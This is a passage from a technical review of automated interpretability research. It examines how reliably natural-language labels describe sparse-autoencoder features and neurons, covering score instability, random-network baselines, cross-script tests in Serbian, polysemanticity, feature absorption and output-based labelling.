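*Intraclass correlations for Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B, from van der Ben and colleagues.*

Rewording a label changes its simulation and detection scores very little, which suggests that these scores respond to what the label means. The scores are much less stable when the texts change. After a new random draw of texts from the same collection, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as chance would predict. Some of the instability between collections could reflect real differences in how features fire, since a feature for programming terms would rarely fire on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between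 two collections of general web text, where this explanation is much weaker.

Average scores varied less. In Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections, including one of computer code. The scores can therefore support a rough statement about a whole dictionary, but a high score from one small sample is a poor reason to trust a particular label. Each collection here had only 320,000 tokens, compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. Larger samples might give steadier results, and might also help explain why fuzzing did so badly here after agreeing so well with human raters.

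### Good scores for untrained models

Firing scores are weak evidence that labels capture a model's computation, because features from a model with random weights can get similar scores to features from a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier test where Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its scores.

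As a control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, with new random noise at each occurrence. Scores fell almost to chance. The scoring model was therefore not giving every label a high score, and features of a random network do fire in patterns that a short label can describe.

One possible reason is that the text already has sparse structure. Suppose a token's embedding *x* is a sparse mixture of directions, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, a mixture of new directions with the same sparse coefficients. An SAE can find those directions even though *W* is random. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they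 leave open which effect matters more.

The random networks' features were simpler, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random networks, it stayed low, and many features fired on only one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word 'Tuesday'" is easy to write and score, and it can be perfectly accurate even in a random network whose predictions are useless.

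This shows that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, because the score could come almost entirely from features that repeat what the input already contains. It does not show that labels for trained models are wrong, or that those models' SAEs find nothing beyond what a random model contains. Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to make the second claim.

Randomising the dictionary instead of the model gives a more mixed result. When Paulo and colleagues left an SAE for a trained model at its random starting values, its labels scored about 0.55, close to chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised only parts of the dictionary in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In one version for Gemma-2-2B, each feature's output direction had to stay close to a random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). Labels for this SAE predicted firing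 with an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

That result is less damaging to labels than it sounds, because the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was still trained. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder's directions at random and trained only the firing thresholds and the output directions, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. A firing score therefore seems to depend mostly on whether the encoder has learned a pattern in the activations. The direction that the feature writes back, through which it would affect later computation, can be largely arbitrary without lowering the score much.

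### The same sentence in Serbian

A label usually describes a meaning, which can be expressed in many forms. If a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" tracks Olympic athletes, it should also fire when a sentence about them is translated into another language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other without loss, so Karne could change the alphabet without changing the language, wording or meaning.

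Karne took 300 sentences of news, instructional writing and travel writing from a set of professional translations. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, and Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script, with a paraphrase of each version. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and two native speakers per language checked and corrected them. Karne ran the sentences and paraphrases through Google's Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each.

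Many features seem to follow meaning. Karne compared each English sentence with its Russian paraphrase, which differs in language, script and wording. On average, the features active in both made up 39% of those active in either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. For the same Serbian sentence written in Latin and Cyrillic script, the figure was 73%.

To test the labels, Karne first selected cases where a feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a widely used public directory of features, and were written by Claude Sonnet. A separate model then removed labels about spelling, grammar or a particular language, leaving labels about content. Karne counted a miss whenever a feature did not fire on another version of the same sentence.

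| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

*Miss rates for features with content labels, from Karne.*

At layer 53, features failed to fire on the Serbian versions about four times as often as on the English paraphrase (30.1%, averaged across the two scripts, against 7.3%). They failed to fire on Serbian in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as in Latin script (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). For example, the "Olympic athletes" feature fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

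The factor of four is probably too high, because Karne used only cases where a feature had already fired on the English original, and the English paraphrase is a rewording of that sentence. Suppose a feature fires on 80 of 100 relevant English sentences and on 80 of their Serbian versions, so it is equally reliable in both languages. When we reword the English sentences, it fires on 76 of the original 80 and 4 of the other 20. In Serbian, where the wording has less in common with the original, it fires on 64 of the 80 and 16 of the other 20. If we keep only the 80 sentences where it fired on the English original, it misses 4 of the English paraphrases (5%) and 16 of the Serbian versions (20%), so the selection alone makes the feature look four times worse in Serbian.

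The example is deliberately extreme, since it treats firing in Serbian as unrelated to firing in English, but it shows why Karne calls the cross-language figures upper bounds. The comparison with Russian has the same problem, because the Russian original is a rewording of the other sentence used for selection. The Cyrillic and Latin versions of the Serbian can be compared fairly, because neither was used for selection. The gap between them is smaller but more reliable.

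Karne suggests training data as the explanation. English makes up 40–45% of web pages in recent crawls, Russian 6–7% and Serbian about 0.2%, and Serbian on the web is more often written in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the same order. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't seem to be a side effect of Cyrillic words breaking into more tokens, because differences in token count explained about 3% of the variation in how many features the two scripts shared.

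Smaller versions of Gemma 3 show the same pattern. At the deepest layer tested, the Cyrillic-to-Latin ratio was 1.33 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 1.18 in the 1-billion-parameter model, where features missed more than half of the Serbian sentences. Karne did not repeat the label test on other model families. The test also covers only the last token, so a feature that fired only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss.

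### Is the label wrong, or the feature?

Karne attributes the failure mainly to the features, which respond unevenly to the same sentence in different forms however they are labeled. Labels by Google's Gemini Flash Lite led to almost the same result as those by Claude Sonnet, with a Cyrillic-to-Latin ratio of 1.36 at layer 53. The miss rate also depends little on what the labels say. Their wording only determines which features are tested, and the ratios stay about the same without that filter.

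A label is meant to describe the feature as it is. If a feature responds to Olympic athletes less reliably in Cyrillic text, an accurate label would include that limitation. Two labelling models that both work from the examples that activate a feature most strongly can easily omit the same detail, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate.

Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand, and the results suggest two different problems. The labels fitted the features' strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences that the features missed. In that 58%, the label is too broad because it does not restrict the language or script.

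In the other 42%, the concept was not in the sentence in any language. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed a Serbian version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands. A reader who knew only the label would not have expected it to fire on the English version either. Here the label is too narrow, because something else in the sentence activates the feature. The split is rough because the sample is small and Karne, the only judge, could see which script each feature had missed.

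Someone relying on the labels would be misled either way. Karne gives the example of an auditor who watches a feature labelled "deception". If the feature responds mainly to English, the auditor could miss deceptive text in Serbian and would not know this from the label. A more general feature might fire on the Serbian text instead, though Karne did not test this, and the auditor would have to know to look for it. Karne suggests drawing the labelling examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts, but nobody has yet shown how much either would help.

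### Labels in a structured language

Some of these errors arise because ordinary language is ambiguous. The label "colour" could mean the word itself, its variants such as "coloured", or any colour term such as "red". *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text labels with a small formal language that has a separate element for each of these meanings: a symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word, and a field matches any expression in a category. Labels can combine elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional, or restrict a match to a context such as politics. For example, the label for a feature that fires on politicians' surnames after their titles is a field for political titles followed by a field for last names.

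Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write and score labels in this language for 100 features per layer in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. The structured labels performed about as well as ordinary ones. On detection and fuzzing, they beat an older method based on OpenAI's for two of the three dictionaries, but they showed no general advantage over the method of Paulo and colleagues. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for that method. For example, one ordinary label described "54" as a sequence indicating a year, time or numeric reference often associated with events, while the structured label matched the string "54".

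The extra precision didn't make firing much more predictable, at least on these tests, but it does make errors easier to find. A symbol label for the English word "athlete" would make no prediction about Serbian, while a field label for athletes would apply to both scripts, and Karne's method could check it directly. The label language could also express the exception by restricting a match to a context. But the labelling model would need evidence for that restriction, and it still works from a feature's strongest examples, in this case ten per feature, taken from mostly English text.

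## Features that one label cannot fit

A more precise label doesn't help if the feature has no single meaning to describe. Sometimes several features share one meaning instead, and each label is accurate only part of the time. Both problems come from the way networks store concepts and the way SAEs decompose activations.

### How unrelated meanings end up in one feature

A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition uses these extra directions. For example, two neurons whose values can be negative can represent three concepts as directions 120° apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction and setting negative results to zero.

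| Concepts present | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readings are exact when only one concept is present. When two occur together, each appears at half strength, so the scheme suits concepts that rarely coincide. But the first neuron's value depends on all three concepts, and no short label fits it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a layer can give frequent or important concepts their own neurons while the rest share.

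An SAE with three features could recover A, B and C here. In a real model, nobody knows how many concepts there are, and an SAE with too few features has to leave some out or combine them. SAE training also rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, which doesn't guarantee that each feature has one meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites a finding that SAEs fully recover the true single-meaning features only if those features are extremely sparse.

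We can test this with words that have several senses, because we can check those senses against an English dictionary. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different senses in the other half, such as the "space" that astronauts walk in and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the same SAE feature fired most strongly on the word in both sentences.

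In GPT-2 small, accuracy rose with dictionary size up to about 49,000 features, then levelled off. TopK and JumpReLU, two newer SAE designs meant to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, did worse overall than the plain design. The SAEs also separated word senses better from about the sixth layer onwards.

The test uses only the strongest feature, which might be unrelated to the word's sense. If that feature represents the word "space" itself, the test records a failure when the sense changes, even though "the word 'space'" would be a good label.

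In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for mixed meanings in more than 600 SAEs. They ranked features by their average share of the total activation and had a language model label a sample of over 28,000 features. A judge model then used each label to rank three texts by how strongly the feature fires on them, a task that random guessing would get right one time in six. The judge was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest shares and 64.1% of the time for the others.

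The gap is small, and it was absent in two of the seven SAE designs. A poor label for a clean feature would also lower the score. But Zhang and Wang found the same tendency in SAEs trained on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and needed no judge. The tendency matters because the ten features that fire most often typically contribute about 8% of the total activation.

### One label, or five

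A single label for a feature with two meanings usually covers only the more common one or becomes vague enough to include both. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. On random text, the label "Socrates" would seem almost perfect, because even predicting that the feature never fires would be right for about 99.99% of tokens.

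A test with equal numbers of firing and silent passages is fairer but can still hide the problem. Suppose a feature fires on 100 passages, 70 about Socrates and 30 about Los Angeles, and is silent on another 100. The label "Socrates" is right on the 70 and on all the silent passages, so it scores 0.85. The label "proper names" covers all 100 firing passages, but if 40 of the silent ones also contain a name, it scores 0.80. Both scores are above the median of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues found for Gemma features. Yet someone who found a node labelled "Socrates" in an attribution graph for a question about Los Angeles would not know why it was there, and they would learn almost nothing about the node from the label "proper names".

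Most methods for labelling neurons still give each neuron only one description. Feldhus and Kopf note that the labelling models often write descriptions that are too broad or generic.

PRISM gives each feature five labels instead. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues (2025) select 1,000 excerpts of web text, each 512 tokens long, from the top 1% by the feature's average activation. An embedding model converts each excerpt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm uses these lists to sort the excerpts into five groups. The researchers then give Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each group, and it writes a label for what they have in common.

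OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but the neuron received labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

Kopf and colleagues measure how polysemantic a feature is by converting its five labels into lists of numbers and averaging the cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs. A low average suggests that the feature has several meanings, but bad labels can also differ from each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron's five labels were often hardly more alike than labels chosen at random, so either the model's neurons are very polysemantic or many of the labels are wrong.

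To score a label, the researchers have Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then run these and 1,000 ordinary texts through the model. The score is the probability that a text written for the label activates the feature more than an ordinary text does, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Labels | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 small SAE | Gemma 2 SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
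| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI's single label | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Single label that also uses the feature's outputs | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

*Average scores for about 60 features per model, from Kopf and colleagues.*

The top row makes PRISM look better than it is, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's real labels. The gap between that score and PRISM's 0.85 is therefore the better measure of what PRISM achieves. The gap is large, so at least one of the labels is good for a typical neuron. But the five labels average only 0.65, and the average would be high too if the neuron really had five meanings and all five labels were right.

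Even the best PRISM label for an SAE feature scores little better than chance. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons can be interpreted more reliably than SAE features. The low scores may be partly due to averaging activations over each excerpt, since an SAE feature that fires on one token in 512 barely changes the average.

The choice of five labels per feature is also arbitrary. A feature with one meaning gets five versions of the same label, and a feature with ten meanings gets labels that combine some of them. One label for GPT-2 XL is "Textile material, food and beverage, medicinal substances", which looks like several meanings that the clustering failed to separate. Labelling also takes about nine minutes per feature on one high-end GPU, or about 17 years for a million features.

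### One meaning in several features

A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary often has several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting is fairly harmless for labels. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both can have accurate labels, and a reader who wants a feature for the letter in either case can combine them.

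Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stops firing in some of the cases it seems to cover because a more specific feature has taken over its role there. Chanin and colleagues discovered this with a spelling task. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the same sentence for a new word. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the activations that best predicts the first letter.

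In one dictionary, feature 6510 closely matched the probe for words that start with S and fired on most of them. It didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

Chanin and colleagues removed features one at a time to see what each contributed, measuring the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25.

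| On the word "short" | What the labels suggest | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Does the "starts with S" feature fire? | Yes | No |
| Effect of removing "starts with S" | S becomes less likely | None, since the feature is already at zero |
| Effect of removing "short" | The model loses the word's meaning | The score for S falls by more than 6 |

Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" information. When Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of feature 1085 and repeated the test, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The feature therefore affected the answer through its information about S, even though its label would be about the word "short".

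SAE training encourages this arrangement. Let *p* be the direction for "starts with S" and *c* the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then *p* + *c*. If each concept has its own feature, both fire at strength 1, for a total of 2. Now suppose the "short" feature writes *c* + *δp* instead of *c*, and the encoder of the S feature subtracts *δ* whenever *c* is present. On "short", the S feature fires at 1 − *δ* and the reconstruction is

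(1 − *δ*)*p* + (*c* + *δp*) = *p* + *c*.

The reconstruction is still exact, but the total firing has fallen to 2 − *δ*. Other S-words are unaffected. Training penalizes total firing, so the SAE does best at *δ* = 1, where the S feature does not fire at all on "short". Many SAEs require every written direction to have length 1. The "short" feature would then have to fire at √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than 2.

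In small simulations, Chanin and colleagues found that absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the specific concept appeared with the general one only 95% of the time, the general feature still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. A reader who correctly predicted where the feature fires could therefore still misjudge how much it contributes. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active instead of penalising their strength.

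Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main features are inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. But all of this evidence comes from spelling, and they could not test layers after the 17th because by then attention has moved the letter information to the position where the model gives its answer.

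They also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the feature for the correct letter and switching on the feature for another. With the best dictionaries this worked fairly well on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, so testing a label only on averages would miss the exceptions.

Karvonen and colleagues later made absorption easier to measure. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how they replaced the removal test with a direct calculation of how much each feature adds along the probe's direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the letter test to families of concepts.

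Zhang and Wang describe a related pattern, feature sharding, in which features fire in different places but write nearly the same direction. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Someone comparing their labels would reasonably expect them to have different roles. But when the researchers added each feature's direction to the model at places where neither was active, the score of the word "aim" rose by 0.56 and 0.61, and the overall effects on the output were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.94). Among pairs of features with similar output directions, about a fifth fire in largely separate places.

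### Units that depend on the size of the dictionary

If SAE features were the model's natural units, a larger SAE would keep a smaller one's features and add the missing ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, mainly for one layer of GPT-2 small.

Some features from a larger SAE improved reconstruction when added to a smaller one, so they captured something the smaller SAE had missed. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but an SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Other features made reconstruction worse unless the researchers first removed similar ones, because the smaller SAE already contained the same information in another form.

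Some of these overlapping features each resembled several features from the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only "blue square". This representation is sparser, but the larger dictionary has no separate feature for blue.

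Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the output directions of the 49,152 features in a large dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for "Albert Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the parts' labels, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature's label from five options 73% of the time, although the four wrong options were random and probably easy to rule out. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, which leaves much of what the features write unexplained. The study covered only two models and no very large dictionaries.

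The label "Albert Einstein" may be an excellent guide to when the feature fires. But if the model goes on to write something about Germany, the label omits the part of the feature's direction that is relevant to that output. A smaller dictionary might have a separate "German" feature for it. Graphs built from the two dictionaries would then assign the same influence to different causes, even though both sets of labels could be accurate.

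The whole set of active features may also be an unreliable guide to meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found a mismatch between how much the meaning changed for people and how much the set of active features changed. If this holds widely, a reader can't get a text's meaning just by adding up the labels of its active features, even if each label is right.

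### What better labels could repair

If a feature has several meanings, giving it several labels can fix its description, provided the labelling model gets examples of each meaning. The surrounding text will often show which meaning applies, as with Socrates and Los Angeles. But the feature writes the same direction in both cases, so if the two meanings need different treatment, other features must supply the difference. Adding more labels to this feature would not identify those other features.

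Absorption could also be partly a labelling problem. The label for feature 6510 could read "starts with S, except 'short' and some other words", and the label for feature 1085 could add that it carries the first letter. Researchers can find these facts by measuring what each feature contributes along the probe's direction, but they need a probe first, so they have to know which property to look for. For a feature like Karne's "deception" example, they would also need a good independent set of deceptive texts. To detect sharding, researchers have to compare output directions, which they can't do from example texts.

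No label can restore a concept that the dictionary left out, or let someone change "blue" independently of "square" when the only available feature combines them. These cases need different features, but choosing another dictionary size creates other problems, because smaller dictionaries miss more concepts and larger ones combine and absorb more. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting size or sparsity won't solve absorption, and suggest training methods that take hierarchies of concepts into account. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

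## Whether labels predict what a feature does to the output

Even if a feature has one clear meaning and a label that predicts when it fires, the label may predict poorly what the feature does to the output. Researchers check this by intervening on the feature.

### The 2023 audit of GPT-4's neuron labels

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, first by observation and then by intervention. They sampled 300 neurons from the few whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence containing each one. They also collected text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the label.

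On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that matched its label, and only 50% of the text that made it fire matched the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Inaccurate labels can still get high simulation scores because OpenAI computed each score from only five strongly activating passages and five random ones, which rarely include a case where the label is wrong.

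For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions. In one task, the model completed sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". If a set of neurons represents the location, copying their values from a prompt about France should change the answer from "Ottawa" to "Paris". Other tasks involved numbers, verbs and times. The researchers ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept, swapped the values of the top 1%, then of larger shares, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

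Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, with a partial exception for numbers. Choosing them by how closely their activity followed the concept in the test prompts worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer, so relevant neurons existed but choosing by label missed them.

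This is strong evidence against using those labels to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence against any one label. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the answer, so a label could be right about a neuron whose effect is too small to notice on its own.

They also blamed the vagueness of ordinary language and suggested using a formal language instead. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". Boggust and colleagues later developed structured labels, but these performed about as well as ordinary ones in intervention tests, so removing ambiguity doesn't seem to be enough.

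Researchers have since moved on to SAE features, and some now base labels on a feature's effects as well as its inputs. These labels do better than chance in intervention tests, but a feature's effects are still harder to predict than when it fires.

### Why the inputs don't settle the effect

An SAE feature reads from the model with one set of weights and writes to it with another, so the text that activates a feature need not resemble the text it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

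Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the input and output sides of a feature agree in Gemma 2. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its output direction most directly promotes. The feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much boosting the feature promotes a token from the list after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

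Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, while in the last third the reverse was true. Both scores were low in the middle layers, so a list of tokens may not describe well either what activates the features in a computation's intermediate steps or what those features do to the output.

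One might hope to solve this by recording the model's outputs along with its activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such records do not generally determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and the score of some token is *x* + *cy*. If *y* is zero on every text we record, the records are the same whatever *c* is. Now we steer the model by adding a feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8). The score changes by

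0.6 + 0.8*c*,

which is a rise of 1.4 if *c* = 1 and a fall of 1.0 if *c* = −2. Even the sign of the effect depends on something that the recorded texts do not reveal.

A large, varied collection of text would leave fewer such gaps, so the proof alone doesn't show how often predictions fail in practice. Guo and colleagues tried to predict the effect of removing single features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. One method fitted a line relating each feature's activation to the model's output across prompts. The other used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part of the activation. Among removals that had any effect, the gradients correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, and the fitted lines did so in 17–35%.

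The fitted lines did worse than a coin toss, probably in part because they used only the activation at the last token. They therefore predicted no change for a feature that fired only earlier in the prompt. Neither method uses labels, but the fitted lines, like labels, are based on what tends to happen when the feature is active.

On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature ranked first by a standard importance measure barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

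### Labels written from a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways to label a feature by its effect on the output. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores, then takes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange boosts the feature while the model processes 32 random snippets and records which tokens' scores change most. GPT-4o mini then turns each method's list of tokens into a label. Both methods take far less computation than searching a large corpus for texts that activate the feature.

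They tested these labels and ordinary ones, based on example texts, on more than 12,000 features and neurons from four models. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, they boosted the feature while its model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the label, so a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being correct.

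Labels based on example texts usually did better on the input test, and labels based on effects did better on the output test, by up to 15–30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally improved both scores. For Gemma 2, the combined labels scored 6–10 points higher than the best single method on each test.

Yet even with the best labels, the judge picked the right texts only about 66% of the time for residual-stream features and 45–50% of the time for feedforward-layer features. The test was also fairly easy, because the judge only had to recognise a theme when the alternatives came from random features, and did not have to predict how strong the effect would be.

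Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the label based on effects was a more general version of the other, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature fires on political events and milestones, and promotes words for days, weeks and months. In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

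A feature's effects on the output can also help researchers find inputs that activate it but were missed in a search of example texts. Some features had never fired in Neuronpedia's data. The researchers wrote prompts based on the tokens these features affect and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in the feedforward layers, mostly with a prompt containing a single such token.

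These labels don't distinguish concepts that a feature promotes from concepts that it suppresses, so the two "Texas" features with opposite effects on "Austin" could get the same label.

Paulo and colleagues measure how well a label fits an effect on a continuous scale, which they call intervention scoring. A language model estimates the probability of the label after reading text written while the feature was boosted, and again after reading ordinary text from the same model. The score is the average difference in log probability:

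*S* = average of [log *p*(label | steered text) − log *p*(label | ordinary text)].

If the label is always ten times as likely after the steered text, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, labels for a trained SAE scored higher than both labels for a random SAE and labels assigned to the wrong features.

These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose inputs were harder to describe tended to have effects that were somewhat easier to describe. The "reputation" feature is one example. But Paulo and colleagues wrote separate labels for the two tests, so the correlation doesn't show that labels that accurately describe when a feature fires are bad at predicting its effects.

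### Four scores for the same label

Researchers must run both tests on the same labels to find out whether labels that predict when a feature fires also predict what it does to the output. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this with four measures, each with a best possible score of 1.

| Measure | What it tests | How Puri and colleagues compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether a model can use the label to write texts that activate the feature | The absolute value of 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that such a text activates the feature more than an ordinary text |
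| Responsiveness | Whether existing texts that contain the concept activate the feature more than other texts | The same formula, applied to texts that GPT-4o mini rates for the concept, without the borderline cases |
| Purity | Whether the feature's strongest activations are all about the concept | The average precision, on the same rated texts, as the activation threshold falls |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept | (*R* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 − *R*₀), or zero if this is negative |

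In the last row, *R*₀ is the proportion of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is switched off. *R* is the highest proportion at any strength the researchers try. If the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the feature off and in 20% at the best strength, faithfulness is 0.18 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.18.

A label can do well on some measures and badly on others. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Texts that activate it contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high, but most new sentences about belts don't activate it, so clarity is low.

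Puri and colleagues scored labels for 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features in one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Unit and source of label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, from example texts | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features, from example texts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| SAE features, from promoted tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

*Average scores from Puri and colleagues. In most of their other comparisons, the faithfulness score in the second row is about 0.17.*

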